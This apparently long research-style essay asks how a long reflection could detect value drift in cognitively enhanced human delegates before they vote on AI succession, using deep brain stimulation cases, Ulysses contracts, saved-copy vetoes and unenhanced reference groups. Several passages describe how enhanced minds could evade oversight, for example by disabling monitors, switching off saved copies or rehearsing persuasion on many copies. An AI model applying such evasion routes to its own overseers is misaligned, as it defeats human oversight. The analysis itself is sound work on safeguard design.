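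Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, returned to the case in a discussion of identity. They argue that a change in someone's sense of who they are is not wrong in itself, since divorce and bereavement bring such changes too. They judge the change by whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating. That standard seems right for a treatment that mainly affects the patient, but it is a poor one for people who are about to vote on everybody's future, because an enhancement that had corrupted their values might feel very liberating.

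### How often does stimulation change people?

Cases like this one attract attention, and Leentjens and his co-authors warn that publication bias is a serious danger in case reports and small series. Larger studies give a less dramatic picture. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2023) list four studies of novelty-seeking in patients with Parkinson's disease in *Corrigendum*, a correction to their summary of the research. Two found no change, one found a mixture of decreases and no change, and one found a mixture of increases and no change. Even a clear result of no change on average could hide changes in individual patients. If ten patients became bolder and ten became equally more timid, the average would stay the same.

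The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality, as can the drugs that treat it, which *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (2025) associates with impulsivity and apathy. Scholars also don't share a single definition of personality, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), a review of the psychological and ethical research, so two studies may disagree because they measured different things. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) relied on memory, asking 32 patients, 17 of them with stimulators, and 32 close relatives to look back and assess changes in the patient. Relatives can report changes that patients haven't noticed in themselves, but they too have to remember what the patient used to be like.

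Some of the changes are welcome. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) followed 49 patients and their care partners, who rated the characteristics that each patient most feared losing. Their ratings of these characteristics rose after stimulation. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (2023) summarises an Australian study of eleven patients and their caregivers, in which personality changes were most pronounced when they accompanied progression of the disease. For some patients, stimulation helped restore who they had been before they fell ill.

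Other researchers have questioned how well the evidence supports claims that deep brain stimulation "causes" personality change. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) take up this challenge and ask how ethicists can keep their claims in proportion to the evidence. Present evidence supports saying that stimulation can transform a person, but not that it usually does.

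The study of 49 patients suggests a useful practice for a long reflection. Before enhancing themselves, people could list what they would hate to lose, and somebody who knew them well could help check the list afterwards. It is discouraging, though, that these researchers still disagree about the treatment's effects, even though they knew when it began and could ask a patient's husband or wife. A committee looking for a slight shift in attitudes to digital minds would have a harder job.

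### Insight or capture?

Even if an enhancement could be perfectly reversed physically, the enhanced person might not want to reverse it. In the short story *Sliders*, the philosopher Pete Mandik imagines brain implants that let people set their own traits on a scale from 1 to 100. A nervous employee can set his courage to 67 before asking for a raise and lower it afterward. But some users start to seek extreme experiences and turn down the revulsion that would have held them back. The worst of them become murderers. They could restore their remorse in a second, but they would need some remorse to want to do so. Those who do feel remorse again are mostly the ones who didn't lower it quickly enough.

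Mandik's story extends Armstrong's worry about lost values to changes that are easy to undo, though it is not evidence of how people would behave. An enhanced person might refuse reversal because the enhancement removed the wish for it, which we can call capture. They might also refuse because of insight, having learned something they could not understand before. Bostrom and Ord compare large cognitive enhancements to growing up, which changes people profoundly but which nobody considers bad for children. A woman of forty would rightly refuse to become eight again for the month before an election.

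An enhanced delegate might refuse reversal by saying, "I can see things now that I couldn't see before, and you are asking me to go blind." Unfortunately, she would say this just as sincerely whether the treatment had given her moral insight or only made her fond of the treatment.

Asking for volunteers could make things worse by giving false reassurance. Suppose an enhancement has corrupted the values of 30 of 100 delegates and left those of the other 70 unchanged. The 70 agree to a trial reversal and the 30 refuse. The trial finds no value drift in anyone who took part, so the organisers declare the enhancement safe.

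### Does the reversal test help?

Bostrom and Ord devised their reversal test to examine arguments about raising human intelligence, not to determine whether an enhancement can be undone. The test is to ask someone who thinks raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would be good. Most opponents of raising it would say no. They then need to explain why the present level is a local optimum, meaning a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were already at one. If the opponents have no explanation, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, a mistaken preference for an option because it is the current one.

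They grant that an explanation may exist. Evolution may have tuned the trait, changing it may be too difficult or disruptive, the risks may outweigh the gains, or people may have no duty to become very different people. They argue that none of these explanations holds for intelligence.

Enhanced people could suffer from status quo bias too. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. A delegate might cling to her enhanced memory in the same way. If she refuses to give up any of it, her colleagues could apply the reversal test and ask whether she would accept more. If she refuses that too, she needs to explain why either change would be worse, and she can't argue that evolution tuned her memory to its current level, because the enhancement didn't evolve.

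For intelligence itself, the test mostly favours the enhanced. Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage, which people offset with a permanent genetic enhancement. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. Permanently reversing a successful cognitive enhancement looks about as hard to justify. Reversing it for a month before an important vote is easier to defend, since people would lose some ability only briefly and might learn whether something had gone wrong.

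The test fails when the enhancement changes motives. Suppose sympathy for digital minds runs from 0 to 100, and someone at level *s* gives a population at level *x* a score of −(*x* − *s*)². A delegate at level 40 gives 40 a score of 0 and gives both 30 and 50 a score of −100. A treatment then moves her to 70, so she gives 70 a score of 0 and gives both 60 and 80 a score of −100. Both before and after the treatment, she opposes any change from her current level.

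She looks biased on both occasions by Bostrom and Ord's test, but their argument from coincidence works only if the standard stays fixed while the trait varies. Here the standard changes with the trait, so people at each level judge their own level best, and there is no coincidence to explain. Her refusal is therefore poor evidence of status quo bias, and equally poor evidence that 70 is better than 40. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, which are the most likely to worry everyone else.

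### Reversal before a vote

A long reflection could require all enhanced delegates to spend a month unenhanced before they vote on AI succession, so that reversal would not depend on anyone's willingness. The delegates could not use the Dutch doctors' rule to decide which state to trust, because they would be competent both enhanced and unenhanced.

Meier and D'Sa consider a medical version of this problem. Their fictional patient Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. When the device is on, her mood is low and she can't face a difficult operation that might prolong her life. When it is off, she feels able to go through with it. She understands her options perfectly well either way. They suggest five ways for doctors to proceed:

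1. Follow the choice she makes in her usual state.
2. Follow her latest choice.
3. Follow her earliest choice.
4. Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other.
5. Redesign the treatments until she makes the same choice in both states.

The first three rules would work badly for a vote on AI succession. After a few years, enhancement would be the delegates' usual state, so a rule that favoured the usual state would let the enhanced decide. If the latest choice counted, whoever set the timetable could determine the result, and if the earliest counted, delegates would have no need to reflect before the vote.

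Recording reasons is more promising. In Meier and D'Sa's version, doctors write down Ruth's explanation word for word, switch the device, wait until the effect has worn off, and ask her again. They show her the earlier explanation only after she has answered. She may also have to repeat the process in the other direction. If she still disagrees with herself, she has no neutral state from which to decide, because the device is always either on or off. She also can't easily separate its influence from her own thinking, since the two blend into one apparently coherent story. And switching the device never fully restores her earlier state, because she remembers her time in the other one.

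Ruth can at least understand her own notes. An enhanced delegate who concluded that AI systems should replace humanity might return to normal and find that she can no longer follow her notes past the first page. She would remember the conclusion and how certain she felt, and would have to decide whether to still believe it.

People often keep beliefs after losing the reasons for them. A retired mathematician may rightly trust a theorem she proved at thirty, even if she can no longer follow the proof, because her younger self was good at proofs and other mathematicians checked the work. The delegate knows that enhancement made her good at something, but not whether it also captured her.

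A simple model shows how much that doubt matters. Suppose that before enhancement she thought succession equally likely to be good or bad. If the enhancement worked, her conclusion is right nine times in ten. If it captured her, she would have favoured succession whatever the truth. If she remembers favouring succession, she should be 90 per cent confident that it is good if there was no chance of capture, 77 per cent if the chance was 20 per cent, and 63 per cent if it was 50 per cent. If she remembers concluding against succession, however, she can be 90 per cent confident that it is bad whatever the chance of capture, because a captured delegate would never have reached that conclusion. After reversal, delegates should therefore have more confidence in conclusions that go against an enhancement's likely bias than in conclusions that agree with it.

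She should keep the belief but hold it less firmly. She should not vote for an irreversible handover when she is 63 per cent confident and could keep looking for an argument that she can follow. If every delegate deferred to what they remembered, their enhanced selves would in effect decide the vote. But this cautious policy would keep humanity from acting on any true conclusion that unenhanced people could never follow, as would comparing every stage with the start.

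Changing the options could reduce the conflict between delegates and their enhanced selves. Delegates whose views on full succession change with enhancement might still agree, both before and after it, to give AI systems limited powers for twenty years. They would have to be sure that they could take those powers back. In medicine, Meier and D'Sa warn that if doctors narrow the choices too far, the patient can only approve a single plan made by somebody else.

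Medical ethics offers little support for making any of this compulsory. Meier and D'Sa hold that clinicians may inform a competent patient, discuss the device with her and recommend switching it off, but may never insist. A compulsory month would need some other authority, perhaps a promise the delegates made before they were enhanced.

### Reversibility and the four tests

Reversal helps most with the first test, noticing that values have changed. Comparing a person's answers while enhanced with her answers after reversal avoids many of the differences that confuse comparisons between people, and if her answers differ, outsiders can investigate why. The method fails if the change in her values persists after reversal, or if she defers so completely to the conclusions she remembers reaching while enhanced that her answers never differ.

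The less changed party is now the delegate after reversal, and she is unusually qualified to judge whether the change was an improvement because she has been enhanced herself, as the Dutch patient had been manic. But both of his conditions were within ordinary human experience. The more an enhancement exceeds what an unenhanced mind can hold, the less of it she will retain after reversal, and after a large one she may remember little more than having been sure.

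Someone whose enhancement has been reversed is also badly placed to resist the arguments in the notes her enhanced self left, because she wrote them, and most people are readier to suspect a stranger of manipulating them than to suspect themselves. She could ask someone who had never been enhanced to go through the notes with her, but neither of them would be able to follow most of the reasoning.

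Whether anyone can stop an enhanced person depends on who controls the enhancement. Leentjens et al. note that patients can stop taking a drug whenever they like but mostly depend on a doctor to adjust a stimulator. That dependence is a burden for patients, but a safeguard on enhanced delegates would need it. In Mandik's story, a monitoring system returns dangerous users to their original settings and locks them out for an hour, and hackers make a good living by disabling it. Their customers are thrill-seekers with ordinary intelligence, whereas enhanced delegates who wanted to avoid the month's reversal could probably disable such a system themselves.

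## Can an earlier self hold a veto over a later one?

A rule that delegates must return to normal before a vote would depend on a promise they made before they were enhanced. They could also promise to let their earlier selves block what their later selves decide. This would be a Ulysses contract, in which a person binds a later self whose judgement they distrust. People often make small ones, as when a man gives the host his car keys at the start of a party because he expects to want them back once he is drunk.

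A host who takes a drunk guest's car keys is sober, and by morning the guest will be too. But an enhanced delegate might be far cleverer than whoever held a veto over her, and might intend to stay that way.

### Ulysses and the young Russian

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the sirens lure sailors to their deaths with a beautiful song. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He begs, they tighten them, and they untie him once the ship is out of earshot. The earlier Ulysses deserves to win this disagreement because the song impairs the later one's judgment only briefly, and afterwards he is glad to be alive.

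The sirens also promise that anyone who listens will leave knowing more. The crew can't find out whether this is true, because the wax in their ears blocks good reasons as well as bad ones. If Ulysses had seen a rock ahead and shouted a warning, the crew would only have tied him tighter.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates, and because of his socialist ideals, he intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of her husband as a different man.

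Suppose in middle age he does ask. He is sane and has changed his mind. His wife may still feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking has no power to release her from it. On that view, the earlier judgement counts because she is loyal to the person who made it, but her loyalty gives her no reason to think the judgement was correct.

Suppose the husband has discovered that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. His younger self wanted the peasants to prosper and would have accepted this as a reason to reconsider, so the change is learning rather than drift. But a husband who had merely grown fond of his comforts might tell the same story. His wife can tell the difference by asking about the moneylenders, because she is as clever as he is and can understand the facts. Someone holding a veto over an enhanced delegate might be less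 clever than the delegate and unable to understand the relevant facts.

### If the later self is competent

Philosophers have argued about similar cases in medicine, mostly involving dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy. He thinks that if she had, while still competent, refused life-saving treatment for any illness she might get in this condition, her doctors should respect her refusal. He distinguishes people's interest in enjoying themselves from their interest in living a life they consider good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy her day, but she can no longer form a view of her whole life, so her earlier view stands. Dworkin calls her right to have it respected "precedent autonomy".

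Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, disagrees. She points out that people sign such documents without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and that they can't revise their instructions once they find out. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape. Dresser thinks doctors should protect the interests the patient has now.

Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo, but both their arguments favour letting an enhanced delegate cancel her earlier veto. Dworkin lets the earlier view stand because the later person can't form a new one, whereas the enhanced delegate can form a more considered view than she could before. Dresser distrusts instructions that people write in ignorance, and the delegate wrote her veto without knowing what being enhanced is like.

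John K. Davis (2008) comes closer to the argument a veto would need. He asks how doctors could justify enforcing a Ulysses contract against a patient who is still competent to refuse treatment. He answers that they should respect a person's control over her life across time, rather than only what she wants now or wanted in the past. A woman whose manic episodes last six weeks might be well for the next three years, and she would have to live with whatever she did while manic. Holding her to the contract gives her more control over those years.

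This argument depends on how long each state lasts. If a delegate enhances herself for a month, she will spend most of her life unenhanced and could reasonably bind herself for that month. If she enhances herself for a thousand years, the enhanced self will live with nearly all the consequences, so Davis's reasoning gives little support to a veto by her earlier self.

A better justification is that the veto would protect other people. The Russian was giving away his own land, but a delegate deciding on AI succession would be settling everyone's future. People can make limits on power a condition of holding office, and an official can't escape those limits by showing that she has become wiser since her appointment. Delegates could accept the veto on the same terms, knowing that they might later be right to resent it. Their acceptance would make the veto legitimate without showing that the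 earlier self has good judgment.

### Self-binding in psychiatry

Psychiatric patients already use a similar tool, the self-binding directive, in which a person with recurrent episodes of severe illness asks doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. Dutch law on compulsory psychiatric care provides for such directives. A woman with bipolar disorder might write that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, staff should admit her to hospital and give her a particular drug, whatever she says.

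Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) conducted an online survey of people in the UK with bipolar disorder about self-binding directives and analysed their written reasons for supporting or opposing them. A large majority were in favour. Most supporters said that illness clearly distorts their thinking and decisions, so they would want someone to act on what they had said while well. Some opponents had practical worries about how the directives would be written and used. Others said their thinking when unwell was still valid, or feared that doctors would violate their rights. The survey measured attitudes, not how well directives work, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

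The main reason for supporting directives is that illness reduces the patient's ability to make decisions, but enhancement is supposed to increase it. These patients also had experience to draw on. Someone who has been through four manic episodes knows the warning signs and what she regretted afterwards, and if her directive worked badly last time, she can rewrite it when she is well. A delegate facing her first enhancement would have to guess what to look for, and she would never return to the state in which she wrote her instructions unless somebody reversed the enhancement.

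The minority who defended their thinking when unwell are more relevant here than the majority. Enhanced people would also defend their thinking, and with better grounds. A psychiatrist who overrules a manic patient is thinking more clearly than the patient, but an earlier self who overruled an enhanced one would usually be the less capable of the two, and would need some other reason to think she was right.

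### Saved copies

If people could become software, they could save a copy of their earlier self and consult it directly. The copy could answer questions, which a letter can't, and wouldn't grow old as a spouse does. Commenting on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong about raising human rather than machine intelligence, the user Kaarel suggests keeping the previous version of yourself each time you modify yourself, so that it can examine the new version and undo the change. Kaarel would modify small parts one at a time, because making a new mind from scratch is far more dangerous, and thinks this works much better if the new version stays honest with the old one.

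Kaarel admits that undoing a change might mean terminating the version of the person that has it. The examiner would then be deciding whether somebody should die, and that person would have a motive to hide any change that might alarm the examiner. Limiting the penalty to loss of office would make it easier for people to be honest.

Kaarel also suggests a way to handle the widening gap between the oldest self and the newest. A very old version could advise an intermediate version, which would keep the power to undo changes. The intermediate version would understand the newest self better than the oldest could, and would explain to the oldest in simpler terms what was happening. But the oldest self would then rely on an interpreter whose values might have drifted, which is also the difficulty with enhancement in small approved steps.

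Saved selves would also need a life of some sort. A copy who stays switched on keeps learning and will not remain the person people wanted to preserve. Even a copy who wakes for only one week per proposal will have lived another nineteen years after a thousand proposals. If people start a fresh copy each time, she stays the same but remembers no earlier case, so the delegates could keep rewording an argument until it worked on her. Lukas Gloor, who has written about how people might set up their own moral reflection, warns that copies might not want to cooperate. Someone who wakes to learn that she exists only to judge her successor might reasonably refuse.

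In his essay on idealised selves, Carlsmith imagines copies of himself working as a team. One copy explores a strange idea or alters its own mind while many others supervise, ready to help if the explorer goes astray. A reader suggested a more secure version, in which the supervisor sends several explorers into a locked room to pursue a risky line of thought. They write down their conclusion, but the supervisor reads it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while denying that they came across anything dangerous.

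An explorer who had sincerely embraced a terrible idea would pass a lie detector test. Using several explorers helps only if they react differently. If each of ten explorers had an independent 10 per cent chance of recognising the danger, the chance that at least one raised the alarm would be 65 per cent. Ten copies of the same person hearing the same argument would probably react alike, so the chance would be closer to 10 per cent.

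Supervisors could instead test for gullibility. Carlsmith suggests, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, that persuasion looks less legitimate if it would have worked whatever the message. Supervisors could give two copies of a delegate the same enhancement, then present them with opposite cases about AI succession. If each copy became firmly convinced of the case she heard, the supervisors would have good reason to refuse the enhancement, even if they couldn't follow either case. But Carlsmith notes that some ideas might capture people because of their particular content, so passing this test wouldn't prove an enhancement safe. The test could also flag influences that few would call brainwashing. Carlsmith's example is that people grow attached to whichever town they were raised in.

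*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a simpler veto. It proposes an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on the answer. Before the AI acted, a "Last Judge" would look at the outcome and could veto it but not change it, so the judge could not substitute a future of their own. A delegation that had spent centuries on AI succession might present its verdict to a Last Judge from before the first enhancement.

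An unenhanced judge might not understand the future they were reviewing. In the short post *On seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Kaarel (writing as kh) imagines people today watching videos from a future in which humans have spent a million years growing into beings the size of galaxies. The videos would probably look like nonsense to them. To judge that civilisation properly, they might have to work through its decisions in order, hear the arguments and become clever enough to understand them, which could take a million years. They might still conclude that it had gone badly wrong, and Kaarel thinks that could be a fair verdict. But a Last Judge who prepared this thoroughly would no longer be unenhanced, and one who didn't would probably understand no more than the people watching the videos.

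### How much would a veto catch?

Suppose one proposed change in five is harmful. The veto holder catches 70 per cent of the harmful changes, but she also blocks 40 per cent of the sound ones because she can't follow the reasons for them. The chance that a proposal is both harmful and approved is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Over ten proposals, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent. Without a veto it would be 89 per cent, so she roughly halves the risk.

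On average, two of the ten proposals are harmful. She blocks 1.4 of those and 3.2 of the eight sound ones, so about 70 per cent of her refusals are mistakes. Enhanced delegates could fairly complain about this record, and anyone who wanted to remove her for worse reasons could cite it too.

Her protection also becomes less reliable as proposals accumulate. After fifty proposals, the chance that at least one harmful change has passed is about 95 per cent, even if her judgement never gets worse. It probably would get worse, because each approved change makes the delegates harder for her to understand. If one of the harmful changes made the delegates stop caring about her veto, they might never consult her again.

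### The binding dilemma

The designer of a veto has to decide whether the later self can lift it. If she can't, the earlier self's mistakes become permanent, and people can learn only what the earlier self can recognise as learning. If the later self can lift it whenever she likes, it binds her only while she agrees with it, when she has little need for it. One commenter in a discussion of self-modification said they had already abandoned several sets of goals while growing up. They thought it too risky either to commit to their present goals or to let their future selves choose freely.

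Kaarel takes the second risk. He thinks some version of the person must be able to edit the initial arrangement without limit, or it will eventually become a "stupid broken formality". For example, rules written for biological delegates might require a quorum to be physically present, so two thousand years later uploads would need bodies before they could hold a meeting. But a delegate who could rewrite the quorum rule might also be able to rewrite the rule about vetoes. The phrase "some version" leaves open which version should have that power.

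The Russian avoids the dilemma by giving the decision to his wife. She can revoke the document if she becomes convinced that he has learned something, and he can't revoke it without her. This works well as long as she can follow his reasoning without changing in the same way. If delegates kept enhancing themselves for centuries, their trustees would have to enhance themselves too in order to understand the arguments, and might pick up the same mistakes. Trustees who stayed as they were could still enforce the original commitment, but would eventually be unable to understand the case for revoking it.

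The later self might keep her word without being forced to. Kaarel thinks that if self-enhancement ever goes well, it may often be because the person honoured a commitment, so he would choose people who have kept promises at a sacrifice and without expecting a reward. He trusts general kindness less because it might develop into a form of utilitarianism (the view that people should produce as much welfare as possible) under which the matter in everyone's bodies should be put to better use. The post's author replied that a being whose values had developed from kindness would probably not kill people for their atoms, since killing isn't kind. The author liked the idea of selecting for commitment but had no principled way to do it.

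Honesty during an ordinary human life is encouraging but limited evidence. Kaarel compares the problem to staying in love, which people manage through decades of change, but points out that the comparison is too optimistic because couples usually grow together. An enhanced person would grow alone and would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be her intellectual partners.

### Delay, supermajorities and expiry dates

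A veto might only delay decisions. The British House of Lords, for example, can hold up most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently. For AI succession, a delay of fifty years would be short by the standards of a long reflection, and it would give other people time to check facts and watch for side effects. Delay works best against passing moods. It would have saved Ulysses, whose urge to steer for the island ended when the song did. But a lasting change in a delegate's motives would still be there after fifty years, and an upload who thought a hundred times faster than ordinary people would have the equivalent of five thousand years to improve her case.

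Another option is to ask several earlier selves. Suppose a delegate saves five copies, each of which catches 70 per cent of harmful changes and blocks 40 per cent of sound ones. The table shows the results under different voting rules if the copies' errors are independent and one proposal in five is harmful.

| Objections needed to block a change | Harmful changes caught | Sound changes blocked | Chance that at least one harmful change passes in ten proposals |
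|---|---|---|---|
| One saved self, deciding alone | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| Two of five | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Three of five | 84% | 32% | 28% |
| Four of five | 53% | 9% | 63% |

A simple majority does better than a single veto holder on every measure. Requiring four of the five to approve, which lets any two block a change, makes people much safer but also blocks two thirds of the sound proposals. This rule might suit an irreversible handover to AI systems, while a simple majority could decide on a memory treatment.

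Five versions of one person are unlikely to judge independently. Five copies from the same morning would vote almost identically, so they would do little better than one. Copies from different decades would differ more, but they could all share a prejudice the delegate picked up at twenty. Saved selves of different people would make a better panel, provided they hadn't all grown up believing the same thing.

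To prevent an earlier self from ruling forever, each veto might lapse after twenty-five years unless someone renewed it. If the enhanced selves decide on renewal, they can end the veto by doing nothing, but if the earlier selves decide, it may never end. If vetoes can't be renewed, people who expect to live for ten thousand years can wait out the twenty-five, which would be a quarter of one per cent of their lives.

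The veto could instead keep passing to newer copies, so that its holder was always fifty years behind the delegates. That copy would understand much more of what the delegates were saying than their original selves could. But the standard would change along with the people it was meant to restrain, as it does when each stage of enhancement approves the next.

### Choosing what to protect

An earlier self might do better with a narrower role than a veto. Gloor describes strategies for moral reflection that range from conservative, where people guard some of their opinions as settled convictions, to open-minded, where they try to learn as much as possible before settling on anything. He considers neither end superior. Someone who feels deeply unsure about ethics has good reason to keep an open mind. Someone who doubts she could resist unwanted changes later, and thinks her present views too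 important to risk, may have good reason to form convictions early.

A veto would give a conservative strategy outside support. Delegates could use it for the few things they felt sure of and leave the rest open. For example, a delegate might have no idea whether AI systems should inherit the future but be certain that nobody should kill people who object. She could let her earlier self block any plan that involved killing them and let her later self make up her mind about everything else. The veto holder would then need to know only what a plan would do to people, not whether every argument for it was sound. A comment under *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that a good process should reject slavery and cults but needn't settle on one correct degree of libertarianism.

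However, a narrow veto leaves out a lot. If enhancement had made everybody adore digital minds, people might accept a peaceful handover without objection, and the earlier self would have nothing to block. She could stop the handover only by claiming a say over succession itself, and her claim to that is much less certain.

One commenter suggested tying the future to the values of 2026, which amounts to giving everyone alive that year a collective veto. The commenter was mainly recommending restraint, whatever values people end up with. On this view, humanity could start with changes that almost everyone regards as harmless, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change and replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes as good, though the commenter wasn't sure that the last of these would get near-universal agreement.

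Blocking only what the people of 2026 would hate is less restrictive than requiring their approval, and would allow many strange but harmless discoveries. The commenter's own objection about past civilisations still applies, though. Many men in them would have hated equality for their wives, so this kind of veto would have blocked one of the changes most worth having. People in 2026 may have similar blind spots, and they can't exempt those from the veto without knowing what they are.

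How much an old judgement should count also depends on what values are. In a separate comment, Kaarel says that people form their values through ethical thought, often with help from family, friends and community, and rejects the idea that everyone has a hidden set of true values that existed before they started thinking. If Kaarel is right, a saved self can say what she wants and why, but she can't settle a dispute by revealing what the person really wanted all along. The others have to decide how much her view should count.

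### How a veto does on the four tests

A saved copy of an earlier self would be excellent at noticing that values had changed. Unlike a delegate whose enhancement has been reversed, she has no memories of the enhanced state that she might defer to. She and her later self can answer the same thousand questions and see exactly where they disagree, though she would still have to ask the right questions and get honest answers. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes a woman with an electrode in her brain who neglected all her obligations and kept pressing a button that stimulated an erotic circuit. Any earlier self would notice a change like that, but the post's author worries more about changes that leave a person fully functional, such as caring less about outsiders, and has no tools for traps that nobody has foreseen.

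Judging whether a change is an improvement is much harder for her. She can recognise some corruption without understanding the enhanced person's reasons, as the test with opposite messages shows, and she can insist on a few convictions. Beyond that, she must either refuse what she can't follow or learn enough to follow it, and that learning gradually turns her into the person she is supposed to be checking.

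The earlier self is also unusually easy for her later self to persuade, because the later self remembers which arguments appealed to her. If the later self had access to the saved file, she could start a thousand copies, try a different argument on each, and use the most successful argument at the real hearing. The earlier self might protect herself by accepting only arguments that independent people had already checked, or by refusing to listen at all. Blocking their ears with wax worked for Ulysses's crew, but only because they already had their orders and nothing he could say would have been a good reason to change them.

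An earlier self's power to stop a later one depends on who controls her saved copy and the machinery that enforces her veto. Ulysses' crew could hold him to his earlier order because they outnumbered him and held the ropes. A saved self is a file on a computer, and if the enhanced delegates run that computer, they can leave her switched off and claim she had no objections.

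## What could a population that stays unenhanced tell everyone else?

A reference population is a group that stays unenhanced so that others can compare themselves with it or be answerable to it. Enhanced delegates would find a few million living people with their own towns and newspapers harder to ignore than a saved copy of an earlier self, which they could switch off. The group could show how far the values of the enhanced had moved, have a say in the verdict on AI succession, and let humanity start again if enhancement went badly.

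The reserve has a precedent. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a case about Amish schooling, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that medieval religious orders had preserved important values of Western civilisation by cutting themselves off from the world.

### Why one population can't do all three jobs

The jobs call for groups of different sizes, with different amounts of contact and power.

| Job | Size | Contact with the enhanced | Power |
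|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Hundreds or thousands of people, spread over many communities | As little as possible | None, so that nobody gains by influencing it |
| Jury | A few hundred at a time, drawn from a much larger population | Enough to hear the arguments | A vote that the enhanced can't override |
| Reserve | Enough people to avoid inbreeding and run an economy | Almost none, and no reliance on enhanced suppliers | No vote, but land and the means to keep it |

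An unenhanced juror who spends a year listening to enhanced advocates is no longer a clean comparison, because the advocates may have changed how the juror thinks. If the comparison group also held a veto, enhanced people would have a reason to try to influence it with teachers, gifts and films. However, people who had spent five hundred years on a remote island as a reserve might make poor jurors, since they would first have to learn what an AI system was.

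The reserve could help humanity recover from a failed enhancement before the verdict on AI succession, but probably not from a mistaken handover. Monks could wait out the collapse of Roman government because nobody afterwards controlled the whole continent. If AI systems were given control of the planet, a reserve would survive only with their permission.

### The yardstick as an experiment

Suppose that 50 per cent of unenhanced people favour AI succession and 60 per cent of enhanced people do. Pollsters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. They also want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

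*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the power. The result is 384, or 388 with a slightly more exact formula, so about 390 people in each group would be enough. Smaller differences require far more people. Pollsters would need about 1,560 in each group to tell 50 per cent from 55, and about 9,800 to tell 50 from 52.

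A single town could supply those numbers, but the formula assumes that people make up their minds independently, and neighbours influence each other. If people live in villages of a hundred and the correlation between two neighbours' answers is 0.05, each group has to be about six times as large (1 + 99 × 0.05), or some 2,300 people. With fewer than twenty villages, no number of people per village would be enough. If the whole reference population lived in one valley, it would be close to a single observation, since one persuasive preacher could change everyone's mind.

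Contact between the groups can also make them harder to compare. In Kaas's 2026 short story *Baseline Drift*, the "unmodified" volunteers at an Institute for Human Reference start improving faster than people on standard cognitive drugs. Cleaner air, fortified food and better lighting have been enhancing the volunteers for most of their lives, but nobody recorded any of it as a treatment. The institute advertises for truly unmodified people and can't find any. The story is satire, but opinions could spread in the same way. If unenhanced people watch enhanced people's films and half the difference in opinion disappears, pollsters will have to detect a difference of five points instead of ten, which takes about 1,530 people in each group. If the whole difference disappears, they will find nothing, and everyone may conclude that enhancement doesn't change values.

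People who decline enhancement will also differ from those who accept it in ways that predate the treatment. Suppose that 58 per cent of the people who sign up already favour succession, and that the figure rises to 60 per cent afterwards, while among those who decline it stays at 50. Enhancement caused at most two points of the resulting ten-point gap. Asking everyone beforehand would reveal this. It would be better still to hold a lottery among people who want the enhancement and compare the winners with the losers. That comparison would be fair for as long as the losers were willing to wait, and they might wait a year or two but probably not a century.

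Over centuries the reference group would change as well. Two groups might both start at 60 per cent support for AI succession, and then the unenhanced one might take up a religion that objects to thinking machines and fall to 50. The enhanced group would seem to have drifted even though its views hadn't changed. In a discussion under Christiano's *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai describes how this could happen without any outside cause. People hold beliefs partly as signals to each other, so standards of good thinking may change as fashions do, and he sees nothing to correct them once competition stops. Christiano doubts that such backsliding would often be permanent. He guesses that we will lose about a fifth of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation, while Dai guesses more than half. Neither has much evidence, as Dai admits about permanent backsliding.

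Archived answers would let researchers compare the enhanced and unenhanced groups with the same starting point. Having many unenhanced communities would also help researchers account for drift, except where all the communities drifted the same way. The meaning of the questions would change over time too. Someone asked about "artificial intelligence" in 2526 might picture something nobody in 2026 had in mind.

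### What a larger sample can't settle

With a million people in each group, pollsters could measure the ten-point gap to within about 0.14 of a point. But they couldn't tell whether enhanced people had understood something or had merely become fonder of digital minds, because either would produce the same 50 and 60 per cent. In a drug trial, researchers can count deaths, and everyone agrees that fewer is better. Here the result is a moral judgement, and the groups disagree about which judgement is better.

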